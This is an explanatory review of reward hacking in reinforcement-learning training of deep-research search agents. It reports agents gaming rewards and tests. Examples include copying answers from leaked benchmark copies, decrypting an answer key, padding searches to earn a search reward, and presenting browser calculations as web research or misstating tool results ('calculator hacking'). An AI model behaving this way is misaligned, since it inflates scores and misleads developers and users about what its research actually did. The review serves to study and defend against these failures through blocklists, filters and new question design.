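# Reward hacking in reinforcement learning of deep-research agents with live search

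## How deep-research agents are trained with live search, and what counts as reward hacking

A deep-research agent is a language model that searches the web over many steps, reads the results and writes an answer or a report, usually with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity each offer one, and several research groups have published open versions. *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, splits the work into four stages: planning, turning the plan into queries, exploring the web and writing the report. A single model often handles all four.

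Training takes up to two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples that include the reasoning, searches and final answer. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts at a question, a scoring function gives each attempt a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The model being trained is usually called the policy, since it amounts to a rule for choosing the next action. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* that imitation teaches formats well, such as how to write a tool call, but gives the model no practice in recovering from a junk result or a blocked site. Reinforcement learning provides that practice and needs no expert demonstrations, only questions, reference answers (the stored answers that count as correct)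 and a reliable scoring function. About half of the methods in the paper's tables skip the imitation step.

The trouble is that nobody has a fully reliable scoring function for research. Reward hacking begins where the score and the research come apart.

### One rollout, step by step

A rollout is one complete attempt at a question. DR Tulu-8B is an open agent with eight billion parameters from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and several partners. It is a good example because Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, published its code, data, prompts and reward formulas and reported quite a few of the problems they had.

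Their system prompt includes a worked example, a request for a concise update on renewable-energy market trends in 2024 and the efficiency of current commercial solar panels. The model first writes that it needs the market trends, then calls the Google search tool with the query "2024 renewable energy market trends". The training software sends the query to Google through Serper, a commercial search service, and appends the results to the model's text as snippets, which are short pieces of page text, each with an identifier. After more written reasoning, the model searches for scientific papers from 2023 to 2025 in engineering and materials science. If a snippet is too short to be useful, the model can pass the page's address to a browsing tool to get the page's readable text. When it has enough information, it writes the final answer and wraps each factual claim in a citation marker containing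 a snippet's identifier. In the example, the sentence on panel efficiency cites one snippet from the paper search.

*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop as a formal decision problem. The state is all the text so far (instructions, question, reasoning, queries and results), and an action is the next token, or word fragment, that the model adds. In the paper's agent, an episode ends when the model answers, when it has used ten turns or when the text reaches the model's limit of 32,000 tokens. Every reward before the end is zero, so one final reward scores the whole rollout, perhaps ten searches and several thousand words of reasoning. That reward is also zero if the rollout stops without an answer.

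Live search sends queries to a real search engine and the current web instead of a stored collection that never changes. Two rollouts of the same question on different days may therefore receive different pages, though DR Tulu's software caches repeated queries to save calls. The connection can also fail. Shao and colleagues accidentally ran out of Serper credits during training, and the search tool returned only errors for some number of steps.

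### From rewards to updates

Most published agents learn through group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each rollout against other rollouts of the same question. The model attempts a question $G$ times, the rollouts receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and rollout $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes the text the model wrote in that rollout more likely, and a negative advantage makes it less likely.

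DR Tulu's training uses groups of eight rollouts. If two rollouts in a group earn a reward of 1 and six earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is about 0.433. Each successful rollout then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58. If only one of the eight succeeds, its advantage rises to about +2.65. A rare success is therefore reinforced more strongly than a common one, whether it came from careful reading or from a trick. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

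Li and colleagues describe the standard arrangement, in which the training code leaves text returned by tools out of the calculation and gives everything the model wrote in a rollout the same advantage. If a rollout contains one useful search, three pointless ones and a correct answer, all four queries become more likely. The survey notes that this slows learning about which early step mattered. It can also reinforce useless habits when the result is good.

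Some agents are trained with algorithms other than GRPO. Wan and colleagues got faster learning per sample with a related algorithm, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out. Li and colleagues also list methods that use PPO, an older algorithm that they describe as more stable on long, noisy tasks. The choice of algorithm affects the speed and stability of training, but all of these algorithms push the policy towards whatever behaviour increases the reward.

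### Two basic rewards

For questions with short answers, developers use an outcome reward, one that depends only on whether the final answer matches the reference answer. Many add a small payment for correct format:

$$R = \lambda \cdot \text{format} + (1-\lambda)\cdot \text{answer}$$

Here the answer and format terms are each 0 or 1. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025), a wrong answer in the right format earns $\lambda$, and a right answer in the wrong format earns $1-\lambda$. Of fifteen training methods in one of Li and colleagues' tables, six use only the outcome, six use outcome and format, and three add another term.

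Reward formulas vary between systems. *WebExplorer* (2025) multiplies the format term by 0.2 and adds the full correctness term. *DeepResearcher* (2025) gives a malformed rollout −1 and any other rollout its word-level F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall between the words of the answer and those of the reference. F1 is easy to compute but measures correctness poorly. If the reference is "16 November 2001", the wrong answer "16 November 2011" scores 0.67 because two of its three words match. Wan and colleagues point out this fault and the opposite fault in exact matching, which gives no reward to a correct answer in different words. They replaced F1 with a judge, a language model that compares the answer with the reference, and got much better agents. Their inexpensive training judge agreed with a stronger evaluation judge in 97.62% of cases. They also found format rewards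 unnecessary.

Even a small $\lambda$ can have a large effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all eight answers to a hard question are wrong, but two rollouts have the right format. The rewards are $\lambda$, $\lambda$ and six zeros. Since $\lambda$ cancels in the division, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as if the two rollouts had found the answer. Any secondary reward can dominate the update in groups where the main reward does not vary, and such groups are common early in training on hard research questions.

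Reports have no single reference answer, so developers score them against a rubric, a list of written criteria with weights. In Shao and colleagues' version, a judge gives each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and the score of report $y$ on question $x$ is

$$S(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k \,\mathrm{judge}(r_k, y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

where $r_k$ is the $k$-th criterion and $w_k$ its weight, which is negative for a fault. Say that a solar report should state current panel efficiency (weight 2) and name what drove market growth (weight 1), and that it should not present forecasts as measurements (weight −1). A report that fully meets the first criterion, half meets the second and fully commits the fault scores (2 + 0.5 − 1)/3 = 0.5. Without the fault it would score 0.83.

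### DR Tulu's training run

Shao and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and fine-tuned it on about 16,000 example rollouts, most of them written by GPT-5. They discarded examples with broken formats and, for short questions, those with wrong answers. Reinforcement learning then used only long-form questions, about 5,000 from collections of real user queries, both general and scientific, and 4,000 from an existing rubric dataset. The policy could search Google, search scientific papers and open web pages. GPT-4.1-mini acted as judge, and the larger GPT-4.1 wrote new rubric criteria during training, a design the team calls evolving rubrics.

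Each training step used 32 questions with eight rollouts each, for a total of about a million rollouts over 4,000 steps. The run took 70 days and about 27,000 GPU hours. More hardware would not have made it faster, because its speed was limited by caps on calls to the search services. The published limit on tool calls per rollout is ten in the list of training settings but five in the discussion of the training curves.

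On four benchmarks of long reports, Qwen3-8B with the same search tools averaged 31.9, the fine-tuned model 53.9 and the final model 65.6. Training with the reward improved scores on tests that had their own questions and rubrics, so the policy learned more than ways to exploit the reward.

Besides the rubric score, the team used three auxiliary rewards, for the number of searches, for citations and for format. The format reward is a shallow check that gives 0.5 for an answer inside the proper markers, 0.3 for at least one citation and 0.2 for at least one valid query. An answer inside the markers can therefore earn the full mark with one search on any subject and one citation of any snippet. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a later agent, uses a similar format reward, which includes 0.2 for having citations and 0.1 for at least one valid tool call. These rewards keep the output readable by the software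 and take almost no compute, and neither paper presents them as a test of quality.

### What the formulas leave out

Neither basic reward depends on where the answer came from. Four rollouts might all end in the correct year for some event. In the first, the agent compared two archival sources. In the second, the model already had the year from its original training and searched afterwards. In the third, the agent copied the year from a forum page that reproduces the question with its answer. In the fourth, it misread a table and got the right year by luck. All four receive the same outcome reward. Zhang and colleagues write that rewards for format and accuracy treat retrieval and reasoning as black boxes and optimise only the output.

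Rubric scoring covers more of the text but little more of the research behind it. DR Tulu's rubric judge receives the question, the report and one criterion at a time. Its prompt doesn't include the search log or the text of the cited pages, so a sentence that meets the criterion scores the same whether a snippet supports it or the model made it up. The citation reward is meant to partly make up for this.

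The reward also doesn't depend on how reliable or recent the sources are. An answer that matches the stored reference string earns the reward whether the agent relied on a government register or a content farm. If the facts have changed since the reference was written, an agent that reports the current facts loses the reward. According to *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), pure outcome rewards in search agents lead to shortcut exploitation and tolerance of hallucinations (statements the model invents). The paper proposes giving rollouts with a correct answer an additional reward for supporting the steps that lead to it.

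### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language-model evaluation, similarly defines it as a policy's exploitation of omissions or artifacts in the objective. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) limits the term to exploits of a reward or a measuring procedure, and distinguishes it from the broader idea of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of any instruction but misses its purpose. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes a variety specific to agents with tools, called tool-call hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through well-formed calls and correct answers while its reasoning and actions do not causally depend on what the tools return.

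None of these definitions requires an intention to cheat. A behavior that earns a higher reward can appear by chance in one rollout out of eight, and the advantage formula then gives that rollout a positive advantage, so training makes the behavior more likely.

An agent that repeats a wrong date from a reputable page has made an honest error rather than engaged in reward hacking. It has failed at the task and normally loses reward. Such errors would count as reward hacking only if the scoring regularly rewarded them and training made them more frequent.

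Habits that the model had before reinforcement learning need the same care. In a side experiment, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B without search tools on a single request, to write a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation (the practice of giving a language model retrieved documents to work from). Some rollouts were Python code. They attribute this to the Qwen model itself, in which earlier work had already found the habit. Code could not satisfy the starting rubric, whose only criterion was whether the response mentioned the first paper on the subject. A reward that ignores a bad habit has a gap, but it did not create the habit. Invented facts and citations call for the same comparison of how often the model produced them before and after reinforcement learning.

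The third thing to distinguish is search-time contamination, in which an agent finds leaked test answers while it is being evaluated. To evaluate DR Tulu on clinical genetics, its developers wrote 47 questions from the supplementary data of a published paper and blocked every search result that led to that paper. Without the block, an agent might have found the answers during the test and inflated its score, but no training reward had taught it to look for the paper. If the training questions had answers on the open web, however, rollouts that found those pages would score well, and the policy would learn to seek them out.

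### Three grades of evidence

The evidence for reward hacking in these agents varies widely in strength, so it helps to sort claims by whether the hacking was observed, measured or anticipated.

A hack is observed when researchers see the behaviour become more common as the reward rises during a training run. *Proof-of-Use* claims this happens with agents trained on format and answer rewards, which tend to overuse a single tool or a fixed call template that reliably passes the format check. The most convincing support for such a claim is a second run that differs only in its reward. Shao and colleagues made a similar comparison to test performance gains, training a version of DR Tulu on random rewards. The versions trained on rubric rewards did better, so their gains did not come only from further training of a Qwen model.

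A hack counts as measured when it has been observed in finished systems but its cause is unproven. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* examines whether reinforcement learning increases hacking or coincides with other changes, such as greater capability. Its best evidence is a comparison of two related models on multi-step tasks with tools. DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes at a rate of 0.6%, and R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning, did so at a rate of 13.9%. Because the models belong to the same family, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of unrelated products. *EvalSafetyGap* still calls it only suggestive and recommends that anyone who quotes the ratio also give the absolute rates and the task design. The tasks were not open-ended web research, so the figures are weak evidence of how often deep-research agents exploit loopholes.

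The weakest grade is "anticipated", where someone predicts the hack from the form of the reward. *LexiHorizon* (2026) warns that an unconditional reward for tool use could encourage redundant searches, since a rollout might earn more by making more calls, and its designers chose a different reward for that reason. The reasoning is sound, but it is a prediction rather than an observation. DR Tulu is a less clear-cut case. It found that the versions with the highest training reward were not always the best on outside benchmarks, and it conjectures that part of the cause may be that the policy learned the particular preferences of its training judge. That explanation is only anticipated, because a mismatch between training and test questions would produce the same pattern.

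Even measured rates are hard to compare. *EvalSafetyGap* says researchers who report hacking should state the unit of analysis, whether the model could inspect the scoring code, the number of independent runs, how they decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour continues once someone closes the loophole. The unit matters a great deal for search agents because failures can be counted per citation, per claim or per rollout. If an agent writes a report with forty citations and one is bad, the failure rate is 2.5% per citation but 100% per rollout.

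## Copying answers from question-and-answer pages and leaked datasets

The easiest way to earn an outcome reward is to find a page that already lists the question with its answer. OpenAI guarded against this in an early browsing model, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which gave the language model GPT-3 a text-only browser connected to the Bing search engine. The model could send queries, follow links and quote passages, then write an answer from them. For reinforcement learning, 90% of the questions came from ELI5, a collection from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and 10% from TriviaQA, a collection from trivia websites. Many of these questions already had public answers on the pages where they first appeared.

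The browser removed all search results and links to reddit.com and quora.com to stop the model from copying answers there. It also showed an error message in place of any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question, or with the reference answer if there was one. The ten-word rule takes little compute and works on unlisted sites, but it can't match questions or answers shorter than ten words, and typical trivia answers are that short. It also misses reworded copies and blocks good sources that happen to quote the same long sentence as the question. The filter was a precaution, so it is evidence that the developers expected copying, not that copying happened.

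WebGPT's reward was a prediction of which answer human labelers would prefer, so a copied answer earned a high reward only if labelers were predicted to like it. In a separate comparison, people preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Labelers judged claims by the quoted references and did no independent research. Nakano and colleagues write that this gave the model an incentive to cherry-pick references that labelers would find convincing, even if those references did not represent the evidence fairly. They saw early signs of this in the model's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question.

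The WebGPT paper also describes a more extreme exploit, in which a model that can fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference. According to the paper, reinforcement learning would probably strengthen this behavior if the model stumbled on it, even if no human demonstrator had ever done it. WebGPT's browser could not fill in forms, but a model needs only a search and a click to copy a posted answer.

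### How an outcome reward teaches copying

Suppose a training question asks in which year a small museum burned down, and a quiz site lists the same question with the answer. In a group of eight rollouts, seven search for the museum, read pages on local history and get the year wrong. The eighth pastes the whole question into the search engine, opens the quiz page and gives the right year. GRPO gives the eighth rollout an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. The update makes the pasted query more likely and the local-history searches less likely. Pasting the question isn't specific to museums, so the habit can carry over to every other question in the training set.

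The size of the push depends on how many rollouts find the page. If a share $p$ of the $G$ rollouts succeed, each success has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, and the successes together have

$$G\,p\,\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} = G\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

With eight rollouts, the total is 2.65 when one succeeds, 4 when four succeed, 2.65 when seven succeed and 0 when all eight succeed. The pressure to copy peaks when half the group copies and disappears once every rollout does. By then the policy has already learned to copy, and the question no longer provides a training signal.

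Copying earns more reward than research only when research fails to find the answer. If the seven careful rollouts had also found the year, all eight would have earned the same reward and the group would not have changed the model. Leaked answers should therefore do the most damage on hard questions, which developers want because easy ones produce no differences in reward within a group.

Rewarding an agent for relying on search results would not discourage this copying, because a copied answer, unlike the answers in tool-call hacking, depends completely on what the tools return.

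### Leaked answers in tests

The best counts of leaked answers come from tests run after training. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a study from the data company Scale AI, tested three Perplexity search agents on three benchmarks. The study flagged a question if the agent retrieved a page whose address contained "huggingface" and the benchmark's name. Hugging Face is a site where researchers share models and datasets, including copies of benchmarks with the answers. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert questions, about 3.4% of questions were flagged for each agent. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In one logged run, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in a Hugging Face copy of HLE and submitted that one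 instead.

Han and colleagues reran the flagged questions with Hugging Face blocked, because leaked questions might be easier than the rest. Accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the effect on a whole HLE score is about half a point, because few questions leaked. That is small, but competing models are sometimes only a point or two apart on such tests.

For HLE, the detector looked for the text "hle", which also occurs in "athlete". It missed every copy outside Hugging Face. The team also limited searches to pages dated before each benchmark's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search, which suggests that later copies and commentary raise scores. This evidence is weak because the date filter relied on page metadata that can be missing, and because later pages also contain ordinary new information. The rates also depend on the search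 tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, possibly because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

### Three levels of contamination

An agent can open a benchmark's home page without learning any answers, so a matching address is weak evidence of harm. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of leakage. In benchmark metadata leakage, a search returns an address that points to benchmark material, such as a repository named after the test. In question-context leakage, a retrieved page contains the question's wording, or the passage the question was based on, but no answer. In explicit answer leakage, the page contains both the question and the correct answer.

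Each level has its own detector. For metadata, the software compares addresses with a list of patterns. For context, it finds the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share and divides its length by the length of the question. For explicit answers, a judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, checks the retrieved text for long verbatim blocks of the question with the correct answer attached. A similar practice question with a different patient age or lab values does not count, nor does a clinical guideline from which the agent could deduce the answer. Human reviewers found that about 95% of the judge's flags were correct on one benchmark. On another, all of its flags were correct, and it caught 83% of the leaks.

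The main experiments ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, on 6,803 questions from six medical benchmarks. Explicit answers turned up for nearly a quarter of the questions from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exams (507 of 2,089). The rate was 7.7% on the medical part of MMLU, an older general benchmark, and between 0.9% and 3.0% on the other four. Three of those four date from 2025, but questions from two of the three had already spread through papers, forums and data repositories.

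After an explicit leak, the agent usually changed its answer quickly. On MedMCQA, its provisional answers were right 19% of the time in the turn where the leak appeared and 79% in the next. Part of that increase is an artefact of counting turns without a provisional answer as wrong. The study also estimated that, on four benchmarks, finding the question's wording raised the chance of finding the answer in each later turn by a factor of 2.5 to 6.7. This is consistent with the agent pasting in the question and then copying the answer, although a widely posted question is also easier to find both with and without its answer.

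Wang and colleagues estimate that leakage inflates scores by up to 4%, but this figure is less reliable than their leak counts. On 149 HLE questions in biology and chemistry, the agent scored 24.83% overall and 20.78% on the questions without metadata leakage. Only three of the 149 questions had an explicit answer leak, so copied answers can explain at most two points. The comparison also assumes that both groups of questions are equally hard, and the address patterns for metadata include common words such as "test" and "question", which could match a page about a blood test. On MedMCQA, which had far more leaked answers, the agent did better on the questions without metadata leakage.

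The explicit leaks on MedMCQA allow a rougher but more direct estimate. The agent got about 95% of the 507 questions with explicit leaks right. If its accuracy on them would otherwise have been 84%, as it was on questions with only metadata leakage, the leaks added about 2.5 points to its overall accuracy. Web access as a whole added about 15 points, from 72.5% to 87.3%, so most of the gain came from something other than the leaks the judge detected.

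Commercial systems can find many leaked answers without gaining much accuracy. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so it could already answer nearly all the questions without copying. Step Deep Research had a leakage rate of 9%. Valyu, an agent with a more curated search system, had no leaks on MedQA but many on PubMedQA, whose questions come from abstracts in a medical literature database that Valyu searches. The paper gives Valyu's leakage rate on PubMedQA as 78% in its main text but as 65 of 100 questions in an appendix.

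### Leaks on BrowseComp

BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose short answers are hard to find, and many developers use it to compare deep-research agents. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) examined the rollouts of five open agents on BrowseComp. They used text patterns to flag searches and page requests aimed at benchmark sites, then used a judge to check whether the returned text closely matched the question. They counted a rollout as leaked only if both checks flagged it. They then closed the leaks and measured accuracy again.

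| Agent | Leakage rate | Accuracy on leaked questions before blocking | Accuracy on leaked questions after blocking | Fall in overall score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 5.1 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 2.7 |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 0.6 |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 0.5 |

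The fall in the overall score is roughly the leakage rate multiplied by the fall on leaked questions. For Agents-A1, that is 11.2% of 45.1 points, or about 5.1 points. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Apodex-mini's percentages are consistent with 34 and then 32 correct answers out of 42, and a repeat run could easily change the count by two. Pang and colleagues have a stake in the result because they compare their own agent, Glasseeker-9B, with others. Their table gives no leakage rate for that agent.

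The logs show more than the averages do about how agents find and use leaked answers. One agent opened a Hugging Face record after saying that it might contain the answer directly, then credited its answer to that record. Others read the published logs of earlier agents, or asked the page-reading tool to find the "ground truth" in a research paper that discussed the question. Agents did not always benefit from the leaked answers they retrieved. One copied a corrected spelling of a benchmark answer from a GitHub post and was still marked wrong. Another had already found the right years from independent sources when it searched for the exact question and found the dataset's answer.

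Anthropic found the same gap with its own Claude Opus 4.6. Its checks flagged 11 unintended solutions in a BrowseComp run with several cooperating agents. After it extended its blocklist and reran those questions, eight of the 11 were still correct, and the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Encrypting the answers does not guarantee that they stay hidden either. The OECD incident report *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) describes how the model recognised BrowseComp and decrypted its answer key.

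### From tests to training

These studies measured the behavior of finished agents, and none tracked copying during training, so their rates don't show how much of it is learned reward hacking. Pasting a question into a search box is also a natural first step that a model might take before any reinforcement learning. Leaked answers are a measured problem in tests, but an effect of live-search training on whether agents look for them has been predicted but not shown.

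When copying succeeds and research fails, the advantage calculation almost certainly pushes the model toward copying, but it is uncertain how often training questions meet that condition. A developer could find out by training two copies of the same model on the same questions, with leaked pages available to only one, and recording at each checkpoint the share of queries that repeat ten or more words of the question. If that share rose with the reward in the copy with access to leaked pages and stayed flat in the other, that would count as observing the hack.

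### When copying is a hack

Whether copying an answer counts as reward hacking depends on what the reward was for. Pang and colleagues accept that using benchmark material may be fine in everyday use. Someone who wants to know when a museum burned down, for example, has no reason to object to a quiz page if the year is right. But developers train research agents to find and weigh evidence on questions that nobody has yet answered in one place, and a policy that has learned to look for an answer key will fail on those.

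One possible way to distinguish hacking from legitimate research is by the origin of the page. Han and colleagues count a clue as contamination only if it derives from the evaluation set. That includes a copy of the test on Hugging Face but not an encyclopaedia article about a museum, even if the article's first sentence gives the year the question asks for. This works well unless the question was written from the page. Each PubMedQA question comes from a particular abstract, and a doctor with that question ought to read that abstract. When Valyu retrieves it, the test no longer measures reasoning without the source, but the research is sound. Question-context leakage is therefore a poor sign of hacking, because the passage behind a question is often the best evidence available.

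An agent that finds the year on a quiz page can treat it as a lead and confirm it in a newspaper archive. Stopping at the quiz page earns the same outcome reward with fewer steps and less risk of running out of turns, so training does not encourage the agent to confirm the answer. A developer could detect copying by changing the year on the quiz page, running the question again, and checking whether the agent gives the altered year.

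On this view, copying becomes a hack when the reward reinforces a habit that works only for questions already published with their answers. This can happen even when a rollout's answer is correct and its citation is accurate.

### Blocklists and filters

The blocklist in *Glasseek* stops the page-reading tool from opening known benchmark sites, such as Hugging Face dataset pages and GitHub repositories, and any address that contains a benchmark's name. The search tool applies the same rules to queries and results. These blocks lowered the score of Agents-A1 by five points, so they do catch leaks that affect scores.

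Blocklists miss copies in places nobody has listed. The leaks in the *Glasseek* logs included tables in research papers, which a research agent needs. GitHub also holds documentation that an agent needs for questions about software, and Reddit holds first-hand accounts that exist nowhere else. A wider list protects the reward better but removes more useful pages from the web the agent trains on.

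Dataset owners' safeguards are weaker still. Some owners put a canary string, a unique marker, in their files so that others can recognise and exclude those files. Han and colleagues found copies of HLE and GPQA from which third parties had removed the canary string. Both datasets also require users to request access, but some people with access had uploaded open copies.

Gaps in a blocklist may do more harm in training than in testing. If the blocklist misses a mirror of one test question, only one answer is affected. During training, the same mirror could be the only way to earn a reward on a hard question, and the update would then favour the query that found it. A policy might learn to search for mirrors this way. None of these studies observed that, but it follows from the same reward that encourages copying.

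Filters that read the page can catch unlisted copies. WebGPT's ten-word rule takes very little compute but misses paraphrases. A judge model can handle more variation, but the one used by Wang and colleagues missed about one leak in six on the benchmark where they measured this. Judging 6,803 questions cost them $221, or about three cents each. At that price, checking each of the million rollouts in a run like DR Tulu's would cost about $32,000. A developer could save most of that by running a text match first and sending only suspicious pages to the judge, but this would again miss reworded copies.

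Screening the questions before training is much cheaper. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) searched the web for the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks and found 1% to 47% of them contaminated, depending on the benchmark, at about $15 per thousand Bing queries. At that rate, one query for each of DR Tulu's roughly 9,000 training questions would have cost about $135. But the search engine's limit on query length rules out long questions, and someone could still post an answer after the screening. Training on a frozen collection of pages with the known copies removed would keep out later postings, but the agent would no longer train on the live web.

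### Rewritten and newly written questions

Rewriting a public question prevents an agent from finding the answer page by pasting the question into search. For example, a developer might replace a museum's name with a description of its founder and collection. But the quiz page still exists, and an agent that works out which museum is meant can search for the original wording. Rewriting also weakens text filters. A filter that compares pages only with the new wording will let the original question and its answer through, so it needs both versions. A vaguer question may also have a second correct answer that the outcome reward will mark as wrong.

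Pang and colleagues write new questions instead. An agent with a search tool looks for an obscure but well-documented target, such as an archive entry or a single episode of a programme. A second agent collects clues about it. If $C_i$ is the set of things that fit clue $i$, the main clues must satisfy

$$|C_i| \ge \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \bigcap_i C_i = \{t\}$$

where $t$ is the target and $\tau$ is a minimum number of candidates. Each clue on its own fits many things, and only the target fits them all. For a radio episode, one clue might give the decade and another the profession of the guest. The pipeline then replaces recognisable names inside the clues with further descriptions, so that the final question contains few phrases that lead straight to the target.

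The pipeline then looks for another target that satisfies the question and has a strong model solve the question from scratch with sources. Finally, a solver with web access tries the question without seeing the reference answer. If it succeeds in fewer than a set number of tool-call turns, the pipeline treats this as a possible shortcut and rewrites the clues that were easy to search. This is also a reasonable way to detect leaks, since a copied answer usually takes few turns, but it will miss leaked pages that the solver doesn't find and flag some questions that are merely easy.

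A model can still rely on what it already knows when the questions are new. GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of BrowseComp questions without searching, a problem that newer tests such as LiveBrowseComp are meant to address. Pang and colleagues warn that a strong model may guess a candidate that fits some of the conditions and search only to confirm it. Each new question also takes a lot of work to produce, since it requires several agents, live searches and perhaps repeated rounds of repair.

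Their protection may not last either. Other groups can reproduce a training run only if its questions and answers are public, and Pang and colleagues released all of theirs on Hugging Face. Anyone who now trains an agent on those questions with live search will need to block that Hugging Face page.

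## Searches made only to earn the search reward

An agent that copies a posted answer at least reads the page it finds. If the reward pays for searching itself, the agent doesn't have to read anything. DR Tulu's auxiliary search reward is a simple count, in which a rollout with $n$ valid queries earns

$$R_{\text{search}} = \min\left(\frac{n}{3},\,1\right)$$

The search reward does not depend on what the queries are about or how the agent uses the results. For example, an agent answering a question about solar panels earns the full search reward by searching three times for the weather in Lisbon.

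A model that rarely searches has few chances to learn that searching helps, and a small count reward for its first few queries can get it past that stage. With the reward capped at three queries, a fourth earns nothing. Once all eight rollouts in a group make at least three queries, they all get the same search reward, so it no longer affects their advantages. Without a cap, every further query would earn more reward, encouraging the redundant searching that *LexiHorizon* predicted.

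Below the cap, the search reward can dominate the update, just as a small format reward can. If all eight rollouts earn the same main reward but only two make three queries, the update reinforces making three queries as strongly as if the queries had improved the answer. Padding with unneeded searches is only an anticipated hack for DR Tulu. DR Tulu is probably less exposed to it than an agent trained on short answers, because exact ties are less common with rubric scores than with right-or-wrong rewards.

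### Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1

OpenAI found a commercial model making needless web-tool calls. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. For instance, a model asked to total some prices might enter the sum in the browser tool and present that step as web research. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new form of misaligned behaviour that the team knew of in ChatGPT traffic across the GPT-5 series. OpenAI's shorter account of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), classifies it as reward hacking, and in its chart calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 has the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour.

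A grader model with access to the model's reasoning labelled the final turn of de-identified ChatGPT conversations. It flagged this habit in 11.0 of every 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2 and 35.2 for GPT-5.4. These rates include turns where the model had no reason to open a browser, so the share of browser calls affected must be higher. Cases in a related category, where the model misstates what a tool returned or invents a result, rose from 65.0 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2 to 206.8 for GPT-5.4.

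Neither account identifies the part of training that produced calculator hacking. A reward for calling the web tool, whatever the purpose, would explain it well, because a calculation is an easy way to make a valid call. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists what appears to be the same behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". That name suggests another explanation, which is that a calculation, unlike a real search, produces no sources that the answer ought to cite. Both explanations are guesses about the reward, so on these accounts the case counts as measured rather than observed.

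Developers may also miss the habit in testing or underestimate how common it is. Before looking at GPT-5.4's production data, Williams and colleagues had the model regenerate replies in old conversations, and from these they forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, about a twentieth of the actual rate. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and production environments. However, they found that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have revealed GPT-5.1's habit before release.

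### Collapse onto one tool

The strongest evidence from a training run comes from *Proof-of-Use*, which introduced the term tool-call hacking. The paper covers only retrieval tools. When an agent runs a program, the result usually goes straight into the answer and an error is easy to see. A search result affects an answer only through the agent's reasoning, and a correct answer looks the same whether or not the agent used the result.

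The paper lists two signs of tool-call hacking. The agent may rely on one tool or one fixed pattern of calls, and its reasoning may stay the same when someone changes the search results. To track reliance on one tool, the researchers calculated the entropy of tool choice at each training step:

$$\tilde H = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i}{\log K}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of calls that go to tool $i$, and $K$ is the number of tools. The value is 1 if the agent uses all the tools equally and 0 if it uses only one.

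The baseline agent, DeepResearcher, has a search engine and a browser, and learns from format and answer rewards. The researchers also trained DeepResearcher+, which has the same tools as their own agent, including one that summarises facts from a knowledge graph (a database of entities and the relations between them). DeepResearcher's entropy fell during training. In tests, DeepResearcher+ made 94.6% of its tool calls to web search and 3.2% to the browser. If there were three tools and the remaining 2.2% went to the third, the normalised entropy of its tool calls would be about 0.22. An agent that opened one page for every search would score 0.63.

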